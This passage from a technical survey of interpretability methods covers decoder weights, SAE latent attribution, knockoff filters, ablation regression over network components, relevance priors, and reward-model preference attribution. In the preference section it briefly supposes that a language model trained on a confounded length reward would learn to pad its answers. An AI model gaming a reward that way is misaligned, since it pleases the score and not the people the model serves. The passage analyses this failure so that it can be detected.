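Weichwald and colleagues suggest also testing each feature on its own. A feature that is unrelated to the behaviour in this test is not a cause. One that is related, but adds nothing to what the other features predict, can be an indirect cause but not a direct one. These rules assume that every causal effect produces a statistical dependence. The assumption fails for C, which never varies, and for any feature that affects the behaviour by two routes whose effects cancel.

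### A large weight on pure noise

A decoder is a model that predicts a condition or behaviour from recorded activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that a linear decoder can give a large weight to a feature that contains no signal. Let s be the signal to predict and d an unrelated disturbance, such as a heartbeat in a brain recording, and suppose that

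x₁ = s + d,  x₂ = d.

The best decoder is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, although x₂ is independent of s.

ARD would not prune x₂. If s has variance 1 and d has variance 4, the best prediction from x₁ alone is 0.2x₁, which leaves 80% of the variance in s unexplained. Adding x₂ removes all of this error, so the evidence strongly favours keeping it. The uninformative feature can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in x₁, but the noise in the two features is correlated, and the best classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁.

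To find where the signal is, Haufe and colleagues convert the decoder's weights w into an activation pattern:

a = Σw / Var(wᵀx),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the example, Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), so w = (1, −1) gives a = (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in x₁ alone. For ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the target. It therefore contains no more than one would learn by examining the features one at a time.

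They tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels in a grid. The signal and a stronger distractor each occupied two patches, one of which they shared. The table shows how closely each method's result matched the true signal pattern:

| Method | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Decoder weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Decoder weights, lasso penalty | 0.65 |
| Decoder weights, ridge penalty | 0.76 |
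| Activation patterns from these decoders | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The penalties helped, but all three decoders still gave large weights to the patch containing only the distractor. Haufe and colleagues concluded that regularisation does not make decoder weights interpretable, because a sparse set of weights can extract a signal present in many channels, and a dense set can extract a signal present in only a few. This objection applies to both ARD and DRD. The distractor's patch was compact, so DRD might well keep it as a region.

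In a neural network, the weight of −1 may be correct. If the network computes x₁ − x₂, ablating x₂ lets the disturbance through and changes the output, so the activation pattern would be misleading in giving x₂ a value of zero. If y is a human label instead, or the network gets s in another way, ablating x₂ may change nothing. The recordings can be identical in all these cases.

Haufe and colleagues note that the roles of brain activity and behaviour reverse when researchers control the activity directly and measure its effect on behaviour. The behaviour is then the data to explain, and researchers can interpret the weights of a model that explains it from the activity. A regression on ablation results has this form.

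### Scores and interventions in language models

Guo and colleagues measured how much the two kinds of evidence differ for SAE latents. They studied one SAE each from GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They selected latents using 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others.

For each latent, they regressed the log-probability of the correct answer on the activation along the latent's direction at the last token. The slope predicts how changing the latent would affect that log-probability. They compared this prediction with a gradient estimate, which multiplies the planned change in the activations by the output's sensitivity to those activations and averages over prompts.

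The gradient estimates matched the measured effects of small steering steps almost exactly, but the regression slopes were far too large. Among latents chosen by FDFI, a feature-importance method that allows for correlated features, the median gradient estimate was 2.8% to 4.6% of the slope, depending on the model.

Guo and colleagues split the gap into three parts, and a tiny example shows each one:

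- **Curvature.** If x is −1 or 1 and the output is x³, a line through the data has slope 1, but the gradient at both points is 3.
- **Omitted variables.** If two features are always equal and the network reads only the second, the regression slope for the first is 1, but changing the first has no effect.
- **Edits that vary with the prompt.** Suppose x is 0 or 2 and the output is x²/4. Ablation changes x only when it is 2, where the output is also most sensitive. The regression predicts an average change of −0.5 and the gradient estimate is −1.

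In the last example the actual change is −0.5, so the regression is right and the gradient is wrong. Gradients describe the effects of small changes, but ablating a strongly active latent is a large change. The gradient also became less reliable in the steering tests as the steps grew. It correctly identified the latent with the largest response per unit of steering in all 28 combinations of model and task when the steps were small, in 16 when the step matched the latent's highest recorded activation, and in 5 when the step was five times that size. Random choice would be correct in about 3 combinations, and ranking by the regression slope was never correct in more than 3.

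Guo and colleagues also ablated latents one at a time. The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and the regression in 17% to 35%. This comparison exaggerates the regression's failure, because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and the regression predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive at the last token. Averaging over all tokens largely removed this problem, but the averaged regressions still differed in sign from the gradient for roughly half the latents in the two Gemma models and for 16% to 40% in the other two.

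The comparison closest to attribution used each method to choose up to ten latents per task, then ablated them together on new prompts. These are the average sizes of the effect on the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations:

| Latents chosen by | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
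| Difference between class means | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Regression slope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Choosing latents by regression slope gave by far the smallest effects, partly because a latent that barely varies can have a steep slope, and ablating it changes little. But the gradient still did better than regression slopes when each effect was divided by the size of the edit. The evidence against FDFI is weaker, because FDFI did better than the gradient on Gemma-2-2B and the overall difference between the two was within the margin of error.

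ARD was not among the methods. It fits all the latents together, which should reduce the error from omitted variables, but it cannot recover effects that the recordings do not determine.

### Sparsity and surface cues

Predictive relevance can also mislead researchers about what a latent represents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. These latents might track reasoning itself or only the words that usually come with it, such as "wait" and "therefore".

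They give a mathematical reason to expect cues. Suppose an activation vector consists of a cue of size a in one direction and a varied component of typical size b spread over m other directions:

h = av₁ + bg,

where each of the m coordinates of g has variance 1/m. When the dictionary directions are perpendicular, an SAE's sparsity penalty λ moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and removes those smaller than λ/2.

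Let a = b = 1, m = 100 and λ = 0.4. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared size. Each of the other coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.1, so most fall below the cutoff of 0.2. Together they keep about 1.2% of their squared size. If the varied component occupied 4 directions instead of 100, it would keep about 50%. Ma and colleagues prove that the retained share falls exponentially as m grows.

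ARD has a similar bias. With orthogonal columns, it nearly always keeps a single weight whose true effect is five standard errors. If the same squared effect is spread evenly over 100 weights, each has a true effect of half a standard error, and ARD keeps about 38% of them, only slightly more than the 32% of irrelevant weights it keeps. A sparse regression on SAE latents can therefore favour cues twice, first when the SAE learns its latents and again when ARD selects among them.

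Ma and colleagues tested the idea in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from web text. They then took a few of the words that most activated each latent, usually three tokens, and inserted them into web text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded. That range includes weak responses and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the latents had a large response.

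Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the remaining latents with another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. For each latent, Gemini wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate it, and paraphrased passages of reasoning to stop it from firing. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and such a persistent search might rule out many useful features. The test also examined latents one at a time, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be distributed over many.

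Inserting words shows what makes a latent fire, but not how the latent affects the model's output. A steering experiment tested that effect in one Gemma model, using its three top-ranked latents. Accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. However, the steering was twice each latent's highest activation, which may simply have disrupted the model, so these drops are weak evidence that the latents take part in reasoning at normal levels.

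### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

Even a list of features meant only to predict a behaviour needs protection against including features that appear relevant by chance. The false discovery rate is the expected share of irrelevant entries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used model-X knockoffs to limit this rate for SAE latents. A knockoff is an artificial column of data that imitates a latent but gives no information about the behaviour beyond what the real latents give.

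Enkhbayar ran 4,096 film-review sentences through Pythia-70M, a small language model, and looked for latents that predict whether a review is positive. From 32,768 latents in one layer, he kept the 512 with the highest average activation. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Create a knockoff for each latent without using the labels. Swapping any latent with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
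2. Fit one model to the latents and knockoffs together. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a lasso penalty on all 1,024 columns.
3. Compute Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|, where βⱼ is the latent's weight and β̃ⱼ its knockoff's.
4. Find the smallest t for which (1 + number of W ≤ −t) / (number of W ≥ t) is at most q, and keep the latents with W ≥ t.

An irrelevant latent is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones have W above t. With q = 0.1, a cutoff with 20 latents above t and one below −t just passes, because (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1. Because of the added 1, the method cannot return a list of fewer than ten latents at this level, which is a drawback if only five matter.

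Enkhbayar's cutoff was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents passed. At most 11 latents could have had a W of −0.158 or lower, since one more would have exceeded the 10% limit. Enkhbayar describes the latents with the most negative values as misleading, but under this method some irrelevant latents should have negative values by chance.

The guarantee requires the right joint distribution for the latents. Enkhbayar treated them as Gaussian and estimated their covariance matrix Σ from the data. With the columns of X centred, the knockoffs are

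X̃ = X(I − sΣ⁻¹) + E,

where the rows of E are random noise with covariance 2sI − s²Σ⁻¹. SAE latents are far from Gaussian. One of the highest-ranked latents was active only 5% of the time, whereas a Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. The 10% limit is therefore approximate at best, and the experiment had no known set of relevant latents to check it against.

Correlated latents reduce the method's power. A larger s makes a knockoff differ more from its latent, but s cannot exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For two latents with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.91, the limit is 0.18. Each latent then has a correlation of at least 0.82 with its own knockoff, which leaves little information in the regression to distinguish the real latent from the knockoff.

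With orthogonal columns, ARD's posterior variance for a latent does not depend on how many candidates there are. The earlier estimate of 1.5 standard errors has a posterior standard deviation of 0.75 standard errors in any case. But if all 512 latents were irrelevant, about 68 would have estimates at least that large in magnitude by chance.

| | ARD's posterior variance | Model-X knockoffs |
|---|---|---|
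| What it describes | Uncertainty about one weight | Expected share of irrelevant latents in a list |
| What must be correct | Linear effects, Gaussian noise, the prior and its fitted variances | The joint distribution of the latents, and independent samples |
| What can remain unknown | The distribution of the latents | How the behaviour depends on the latents |

The knockoff guarantee holds on average over repeated experiments, so it does not give the probability that a particular latent is relevant. A model with a spike-and-slab prior does give this probability. Averaging the probabilities of no effect over a list of latents estimates the share of false discoveries in the list, but this estimate is reliable only if the prior is.

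Under knockoffs, too, a feature is irrelevant if it adds no predictive information once the other candidates are known. By that standard, x₂ in the noise-cancelling example is a true discovery, and so is a latent that is only a proxy for one of the 32,256 that Enkhbayar left out. He warns that the selected latents are not necessarily causal. Because the labels came from people, the list does not even show which latents predict Pythia's own output.

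ARD can be combined with knockoffs. Step 2 allows any measure of importance that treats a latent and its knockoff alike, so one could fit ARD to both sets of columns and use the sizes of the posterior means in place of the lasso weights. This would supply the cutoff that ARD lacks, but it would double the number of columns and require modelling the distribution of the latents.

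## Relevance priors fitted to ablation experiments

Ablation experiments avoid many of the problems of recorded activations because the researcher chooses which components to switch off. If the choice is random, no hidden component can influence it. The researcher then regresses the output on the masks, which are lists of ones and zeros that record which components were on in each run. Each weight estimates the average causal effect on the output of leaving that component on while the others are switched on and off at random.

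Consider again the model that refuses dangerous requests if latent A or latent B is active, cannot refuse without latent C, and makes no use of latent D. Suppose we give it one dangerous request many times, ablate each latent independently at a fixed rate, and score a refusal as 1. With unlimited runs, least squares gives these weights:

| Latent | 5% ablation rate | 50% ablation rate |
|---|---|---|
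| A | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

C gets the largest weight, and D gets none. A regression on recorded activations would miss C. The weights of A and B depend heavily on the ablation rate, because removing one of them matters only when the other is off too. Reports of such weights should therefore include the ablation rate.

### COAR: least squares with many runs

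Shah and colleagues call their version of this regression COAR, for "component attribution via regression". Besides the 100,000 runs on the ResNet-50's 22,720 filters, they did 50,000 runs on a ResNet-18, ablating 10% of its 2,306 filters each time, and 200,000 on a Vision Transformer, ablating 5% of its 82,944 components. Each least-squares fit also includes a constant term.

To test the weights, they predicted the results of new random ablations. For the ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs. The best of four baselines was leave-one-out, which ablates each filter alone and adds up the effects. It reached 0.34. The other three baselines rely on gradients. The comparison favours COAR somewhat, since its training runs and the test runs both switch off 1,136 filters at a time. COAR is less accurate when the test ablation rate differs from the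 training rate. For the ResNet-18, its correlation was 0.74 at the training rate of 10% and 0.68 at 15%.

A correlation of 0.65 leaves 58% of the variance in the output unexplained. Part of this comes from interactions between components, which no linear model can capture, and part from errors in the estimated weights, which a better prior could reduce. Almost none of it is measurement noise, because the same mask always gives essentially the same output.

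A rough calculation separates the two. Let r be the variance of the additive part of the output divided by the variance due to interactions. With n runs and p components, errors in the least-squares weights add about p/(n − p) times the interaction variance to the predictions, so

correlation ≈ r / √((r + 1)(r + p/(n − p))).

With perfect weights, the correlation would be √(r/(r + 1)). Solving for r gives the last column of this table, which includes two language models that Shah and colleagues also tested:

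| Network | Components | Runs | Reported correlation | Estimate with perfect weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 64,512 | 200,000 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Phi-2 | 55,552 | 100,000 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The formula seems reasonably accurate. It predicts that using a fifth of the runs would lower the ResNet-18's correlation from 0.70 to 0.63, and Shah and colleagues measured 0.65. A better prior would hardly improve the predictions for the ResNet-18, which had more than 20 runs per filter, but it could help much more with Phi-2, which had fewer than two per component.

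A relevance prior might also reduce the number of runs needed. COAR still beat leave-one-out on the ResNet-50 with only 20,000 runs, but there were fewer runs than filters, so the weights depend on the solver.

COAR's masks also let us determine only the differences between the weights, not their common level, however many runs there are. Every run ablates the same number of components, so we can add 1 to every weight, subtract the number of active components from the constant, and get exactly the same predictions. This does not affect a ranking, but it matters when deciding which weights are zero. With a sparse prior, we settle the level by assuming that most weights are near zero. Varying the number of ablated components avoids the problem.

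COAR gives almost every filter a non-zero weight, but its rankings can still be used to select a small set of filters. To make the ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence", Shah and colleagues used a t-test to compare each filter's weights on fence images with its weights on other images. Zeroing the top eight filters lowered accuracy on fences from 66% to 20% and preserved overall accuracy.

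### Fewer runs with the lasso

*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a sparse prior to greatly reduce the number of runs. It attributes a language model's response to sentences in the prompt, so an ablation deletes sentences. Each run deletes each sentence with probability one half, and the lasso fits the weights of a linear model. The linear model predicts log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the original response, because a linear model's predictions can fall outside the range 0 to 1 and probabilities cannot. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the response. Least squares would have needed at least 99 runs.

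They explain this with a standard result on sparse regression. If the masks are random and independent, the number of runs needed grows as k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. A counting argument gives the intuition. There are 152,096 ways to choose 3 sentences from 98, so identifying the right three takes about 17 yes-or-no answers. With 9,800 sentences it takes about 37. Having a hundred times as many sentences roughly doubles the information required, whereas least squares would need a hundred times as many runs.

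ContextCite with 32 runs did at least as well as leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on three datasets and two language models. It predicted the effects of new ablations less accurately when the components were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a response may depend on many words, which would make the weights less sparse, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do. They also expect the linear model to fail when several sentences contain the same information. They advise users to hold out a few ablations as a check.

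Networks are harder to study this way than prompts, because a classifier with half its filters zeroed would probably be useless, while a prompt with half its sentences missing is still readable. Lower ablation rates make each run less informative. The information a run gives about a weight is proportional to α(1 − α), where α is the ablation rate. This is 0.25 at a rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 5%, so for the same amount of noise, a 5% rate needs about five times as many runs.

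Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, nevertheless made the lasso work for attention heads. In each run, they zeroed a random subset of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on a small set of problems. They balanced the masks so that every head was off about equally often, which gave more stable results than independent draws. They then zeroed the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy this removed, compared with two searches that ablate heads one at a time:

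| Task | Greedy search, 5,120 runs | Each head once, 1,024 runs | Lasso, 100 to 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

The lasso came close to the greedy search on most tasks with a small fraction of the runs, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by less than three points. The maths result is higher than the average over three random seeds, which was 40.6 points. The lists were also less reliable than the accuracy figures suggest. With 100 runs, the lasso found on average one of the two most important maths heads and a third of the top five, as judged by ablating each head alone. With 300 runs it found just over half of the top five, which leaves room for a better prior to improve on it.

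Bair and colleagues also noticed that relevant heads sometimes belong to the same group, which means they share key and value projections (two of the matrices that determine what a head reads). DRD could use this grouping directly as its kernel. However, one or two of their roughly two dozen lists would probably include two heads from the same group by chance, so the three examples they name are weak evidence.

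Researchers have not settled on an ablation rate. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes ablating 75% of a model's heads in each of 10,000 runs per sample and fitting an elastic net. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) first used 256 runs with 32 heads ablated, then 1,024 runs with 8 ablated to reduce the confusion caused by ablating many heads at once. It fitted the weights with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one column at a time, and stopped at 20 columns. The weights depend on the ablation rate, so results from these designs are hard to compare.

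Reusing the results of earlier ablations also saves runs. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) ablates prompt tokens to learn how much to rely on each attention head when estimating a token's influence. It can then score tokens for a new response using attention weights, without further ablations.

### Relevance priors in published work

There seems to be no published work that fits ARD, DRD, a horseshoe or a spike-and-slab prior to the ablation masks of a neural network, so using ARD or DRD for this purpose is only a proposal for now.

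Several researchers have put these priors on a network's own weights during training. *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors* (2017) uses the horseshoe to turn off nodes that don't help explain the data, and *Spike-and-slab shrinkage priors for structurally sparse Bayesian neural networks* (2023) uses spike-and-slab priors to select nodes. *Interpretable Outcome Prediction with Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks in Intensive Care* (2019) applies a horseshoe to inputs, with one scale shared by all the weights from each input, much like MacKay's original ARD. These methods build a sparse network rather than explain one that is already trained.

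Bayesian regression on perturbed inputs is closer to the proposal. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) fits such a regression to a classifier's outputs near one example, using perturbations selected to be informative rather than random ones. Ablation masks could be selected in the same way, by choosing those whose outcomes are most uncertain under the current fit, which could reduce the number of ablations needed.

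*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayes' rule to ablations differently. It studies a small network that predicts the features of 350 animals, using masks that ablate some of the 24 units representing the network's current task and leave the others on. Every mask has the same prior probability and is then weighted by the odds a/(1 − a), where a is the network's accuracy with that mask. A mask with 95% accuracy therefore counts 19 times as much as one with 50%. If a unit is on in nearly all the heavily weighted masks, the task depends on it.

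The result is a distribution over masks that work, while ARD gives a distribution over unknown weights. More runs narrow ARD's distribution, but many masks would still work even if the network were completely known. The uniform prior also gives sparse masks no higher probability than dense ones. Evaluating all 16.8 million masks for 36 tasks took Nam and colleagues nearly 100 GPU-hours, although a learned sampler gave a good approximation with about 1% of the computation.

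*CIRCUS* (2026) scores each connection in a circuit by the share of analysis settings in which it survives, and likens this score to the probability of a real effect under a Bayesian prior. All the settings use the same attribution run, so the score measures how much the result depends on the analyst's thresholds but cannot measure how much it would change with new data.

### A procedure for ARD or DRD

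To use a relevance prior for attribution, one would keep the masks of COAR and replace least squares. The whole procedure could look like this:

1. Choose an output that a sum of effects can plausibly describe, such as the difference between two logits. Convert a probability p to log(p/(1 − p)).
2. Choose the components and the type of ablation, such as attention heads set to their average activations.
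3. Choose the ablation rate with a few trial runs. A higher rate gives more information per run until the network breaks down.
4. Draw each mask by ablating every component independently at that rate. Run the network with each mask, record the output, and set aside a random fifth of the runs.
5. Subtract the mean from the remaining outputs and from each column of the masks, which removes the constant term.
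6. Fit ARD to these runs. For DRD, first choose a kernel from other information, such as shared layers or output directions.
7. Choose a cutoff and list the components above it.
8. Predict the outputs of the runs set aside in step 4. Then ablate the listed components together, and compare the effect with that of random sets of the same size.

Step 7 is easier with ablations than with recorded activations, because model-X knockoffs require the joint distribution of the columns, and here the researcher sets it. If the ablations are independent, a second set of masks, drawn the same way but never applied to the network, provides valid knockoffs. ARD fitted to both sets can then use the knockoff cutoff, whose guarantee holds even when components interact.

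But knockoffs only protect against listing components that have no effect. In a real network, most components probably have some small effect on the output, so a list could satisfy the guarantee and still be far too long. A cutoff at the smallest effect worth explaining may be more useful.

### What the prior could save and cost

With many runs per component, ARD does little more than remove or shrink small estimates. The large savings come from using fewer runs than components, and they depend on how sparse the effects are.

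Suppose that r, the ratio of the additive part's variance to the interactions' variance in the ResNet-50's output, is 1.14, as in the earlier estimate. If 30 filters contribute equally to the additive part and the others contribute nothing, each relevant weight would be five times its standard error after about 660 runs, assuming the fit has identified the right filters. If 3,000 filters contribute equally, the same precision would take about 66,000 runs. COAR uses 100,000 runs, so the first case would need over 99% fewer and the second about a third fewer.

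The lasso would also capture much of this saving. DRD could save more if relevant components cluster under the chosen kernel. But DRD's large advantage over the lasso in the noiseless block tests is unlikely to carry over to ablation data, because interactions make that data much noisier.

The computation is heavy when there are many runs. For the Vision Transformer's 82,944 components, ARD's posterior covariance matrix has 6.9 billion entries and fills 55 gigabytes in double precision. Inverting a matrix this large takes about a minute on a GPU that performs 10¹³ operations per second, so 100 rounds would take over an hour and a half for a single image. Least squares needs only one inversion for all the images because they share the same masks, but ARD has to repeat the work for each image because the prior variances differ between images.

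ARD is much faster to fit with fewer runs. With 5,000 runs, it can use the 5,000 × 5,000 covariance of the outputs, and 100 rounds take about a minute. DRD's Laplace approximation still needs a matrix with one row per component, however few runs there are. The practical alternative is to choose the hyperparameters by cross-validation, as Wu and colleagues did in the gambling task. If the links between components are sparse, each step of the search for the variances would then take about as much computation as a round of ARD.

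An ablation run on a small image classifier takes so little compute that collecting more runs may be easier than improving the prior. Attention heads in large language models look like a better place to start, because each run saved there is one in which the model would have to work through a whole set of problems, while a regression with 1,024 columns takes a fraction of a second per round.

### Testing the method

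The clearest test uses a network with known mechanisms. One can set the weights of a small network by hand so that some relevant components are close together under the kernel and others are scattered, then count the relevant components each method misses and the irrelevant ones it keeps. Including a pair of redundant components would show whether each method drops one or both.

Planting a behaviour through training is more realistic but less informative. Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images in which half of the aeroplanes had a blue square. Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%, and ablating 25 filters chosen with COAR raised it back to 84%. This is good evidence that the 25 filters matter, but nobody knows exactly which filters respond to the square, so we can't tell how many COAR missed.

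Predicting held-out ablations tests a list of relevant features without requiring a known mechanism. The test should include several ablation rates and report squared error as well as correlation, because halving every weight leaves the correlation unchanged. Accurate predictions are still weak evidence for a particular list, since very different lists can predict almost equally well. Researchers who repeatedly check results and revise the list also need error bars that account for the repeated checking and revision. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides such error bars for causal claims about networks.

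Even on their own, error bars on the weights would be an advance. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) observes that researchers seldom report uncertainty when they search for circuits. One can check 95% intervals by measuring each component's effect precisely and counting how many intervals contain the measured effect, which should be about 95% of them. Each measurement uses many pairs of runs, with the component on in one run and off in the other, and the other components masked identically within each pair.

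ARD's intervals would probably fail this test for the components that matter. When the columns are orthogonal and the noise is Gaussian, the coverage depends on the true effect:

| True effect, in standard errors | ARD's 95% intervals that contain it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 85% |

Coverage is poor for moderate effects partly because a pruned weight has an interval of zero width. If 30 of 22,720 filters mattered, the average coverage over all filters would be about 97% and would hide the problem, so the test has to measure coverage separately for relevant and irrelevant components. Sampling the variances, as DRD's MCMC version does, should give better calibrated intervals but would take much longer.

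ARD and DRD need to beat the lasso with the same number of runs, including any used to choose the ablation rate or the kernel. All three should use the same masks, and the lasso's penalty should be chosen by cross-validation on those masks, since a badly tuned penalty would make the lasso too easy to beat. The comparison should also include gradient methods. Those in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used about 2,000 backward passes on attention heads and MLP blocks, and the lasso on random masks already looks competitive with them in number of runs. For DRD, the most informative baseline is ARD on the same runs, because this comparison isolates the effect of coupling the variances.

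## Attributing reward and preference to features

Developers of language models often train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers as people would, and then train the language model to earn high scores. A relevance prior could help answer two separate questions about rewards. One is which features raise the score from a learned reward function, which researchers can study using its scores or the human comparisons used to train it. The other is which reward would explain an agent's behaviour when only its actions are known.

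### A relevance prior for comparisons

Preference data usually consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. Let x_A and x_B list the features of two answers, such as their length or the activations of SAE latents. The Bradley-Terry model sets

P(A preferred to B) = s(wᵀ(x_A − x_B)),  s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If answer A has one more unit than answer B of a feature with weight 0.4, and the answers are otherwise equal, people prefer A 60% of the time. This preference depends only on the difference in reward, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

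To add ARD, give each weight wⱼ its own prior variance vⱼ, as before. Let dᵢ be the features of the preferred answer in pair i minus those of the rejected one. The evidence is

p(choices | v) = ∫ ∏ s(wᵀdᵢ) N(w; 0, V) dw.

This integral has no closed form, because the logistic factors are not Gaussian. Tipping's relevance vector machine handles yes-or-no outcomes with a Laplace approximation, which works the same way here:

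1. Hold the variances fixed and find the weights ŵ that maximise Σ log s(wᵀdᵢ) − ½ Σ wⱼ²/vⱼ.
2. Replace the posterior with a Gaussian centred at ŵ, with covariance M = (DᵀBD + V⁻¹)⁻¹. The rows of D are the dᵢ, and B is diagonal with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ = s(ŵᵀdᵢ).
3. Update each variance with MacKay's rule, using ŵ as the posterior mean, and return to step 1.

Alternatives include sampling the weights and replacing each logistic curve with a Gaussian-shaped lower bound, which restores a closed form. DRD needs a second approximation because it must also average out its hidden values u. Wu and colleagues left binary outcomes to future work but saw "no conceptual barrier" to the extension.

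Suppose the answers in each of 100 pairs differ only in whether they have a certain feature. ARD removes the feature if the answers with it win between 45 and 55 times. If they win 60 times, the best-fitting weight is 0.41 and ARD shrinks it to 0.30, which predicts a win rate of 57.5%. About 27% of the time, ARD keeps a feature that people don't care about, nearly as often as in the Gaussian case.

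Rare features are a bigger problem. If a latent differs between the two answers in only two pairs, and the answer with it wins both or loses both, the evidence has no maximum at any finite variance, so the weight can grow without limit. This has a 50% chance of happening even when the latent has no effect. SAEs have many latents that rarely fire, so ARD would need a minimum number of pairs per latent or a penalty on large variances, which DRD's prior on u provides.

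### What comparisons cannot teach

If a feature is equal in both answers of every pair, its column of D is zero and the choices contain no information about its weight. ARD does not prune such a feature, because the evidence is the same for every value of vⱼ and the EM update leaves the variance at its initial value. A researcher should report the feature as untested, because people may care about it a great deal.

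*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) calls the features that vary within pairs a dataset's measurable preferences. It compares the datasets PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators had the same instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and they differed more in content, such as whether they discussed environmental issues. A reward model can therefore learn some preferences from each dataset that it cannot learn from the other.

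Features that vary can still be impossible to separate. Suppose that the better answer in every pair is also the longer one, and that on suitable scales the differences in length and quality are always equal. The choices then depend only on the sum of the weights on length and quality, so a reward of 1 per unit of length fits exactly as well as a reward of 1 per unit of quality. If one answer is padded so that it is one unit longer than the other but no better, the length reward predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time, while the quality reward predicts 50%. A language model trained on the length reward would learn to pad. More pairs of the same kind would not separate the two weights, but pairs in which the longer answer is worse would.

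In real data, length is only partly confounded with other features. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how strongly annotators favoured more verbose answers, and the scores were positive in all three datasets (0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in general arena data). These scores do not show whether people like length itself or the extra information in longer answers. Movva and colleagues include the difference in word count in their regression, which separates length from other features to the extent that they vary independently.

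In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably likes small classes, but Brown also comes first alphabetically, and a standard Bradley-Terry model treats both explanations as equally plausible. The three also say it is unclear how to place a prior over the weights of a neural network's embedding.

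They solve this by choosing better columns. A language model lists reasons for preferring one option to another and condenses them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. Ridge regression then finds a direction for each one in the 4,096-dimensional embedding. They used these ten directions to fit a separate preference model to each participant's 20 choices. Accuracy on held-out choices was higher than with ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films. For films, however, the ten directions of greatest variance predicted choices about as well, so the advantage of the named dimensions there was that people could interpret them.

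Some participants also corrected the model's guesses about why they had chosen an option. Wojtowicz and colleagues used the corrections to set the mean of a Gaussian prior on the weights, whereas ARD's prior always has mean zero. This usually improved accuracy by a further 2 to 5 points. In one film condition it did not improve accuracy, yet participants still preferred the resulting summaries of their taste, so people's approval is weak evidence that an attribution is correct.

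### Breaking preferences into sparse features

Most recent work on this problem uses SAEs, which make few latents active in any one answer. A reward model with only 200 active latents per answer can still depend on 60,000 weights across all answers. ARD reduces the number of non-zero weights.

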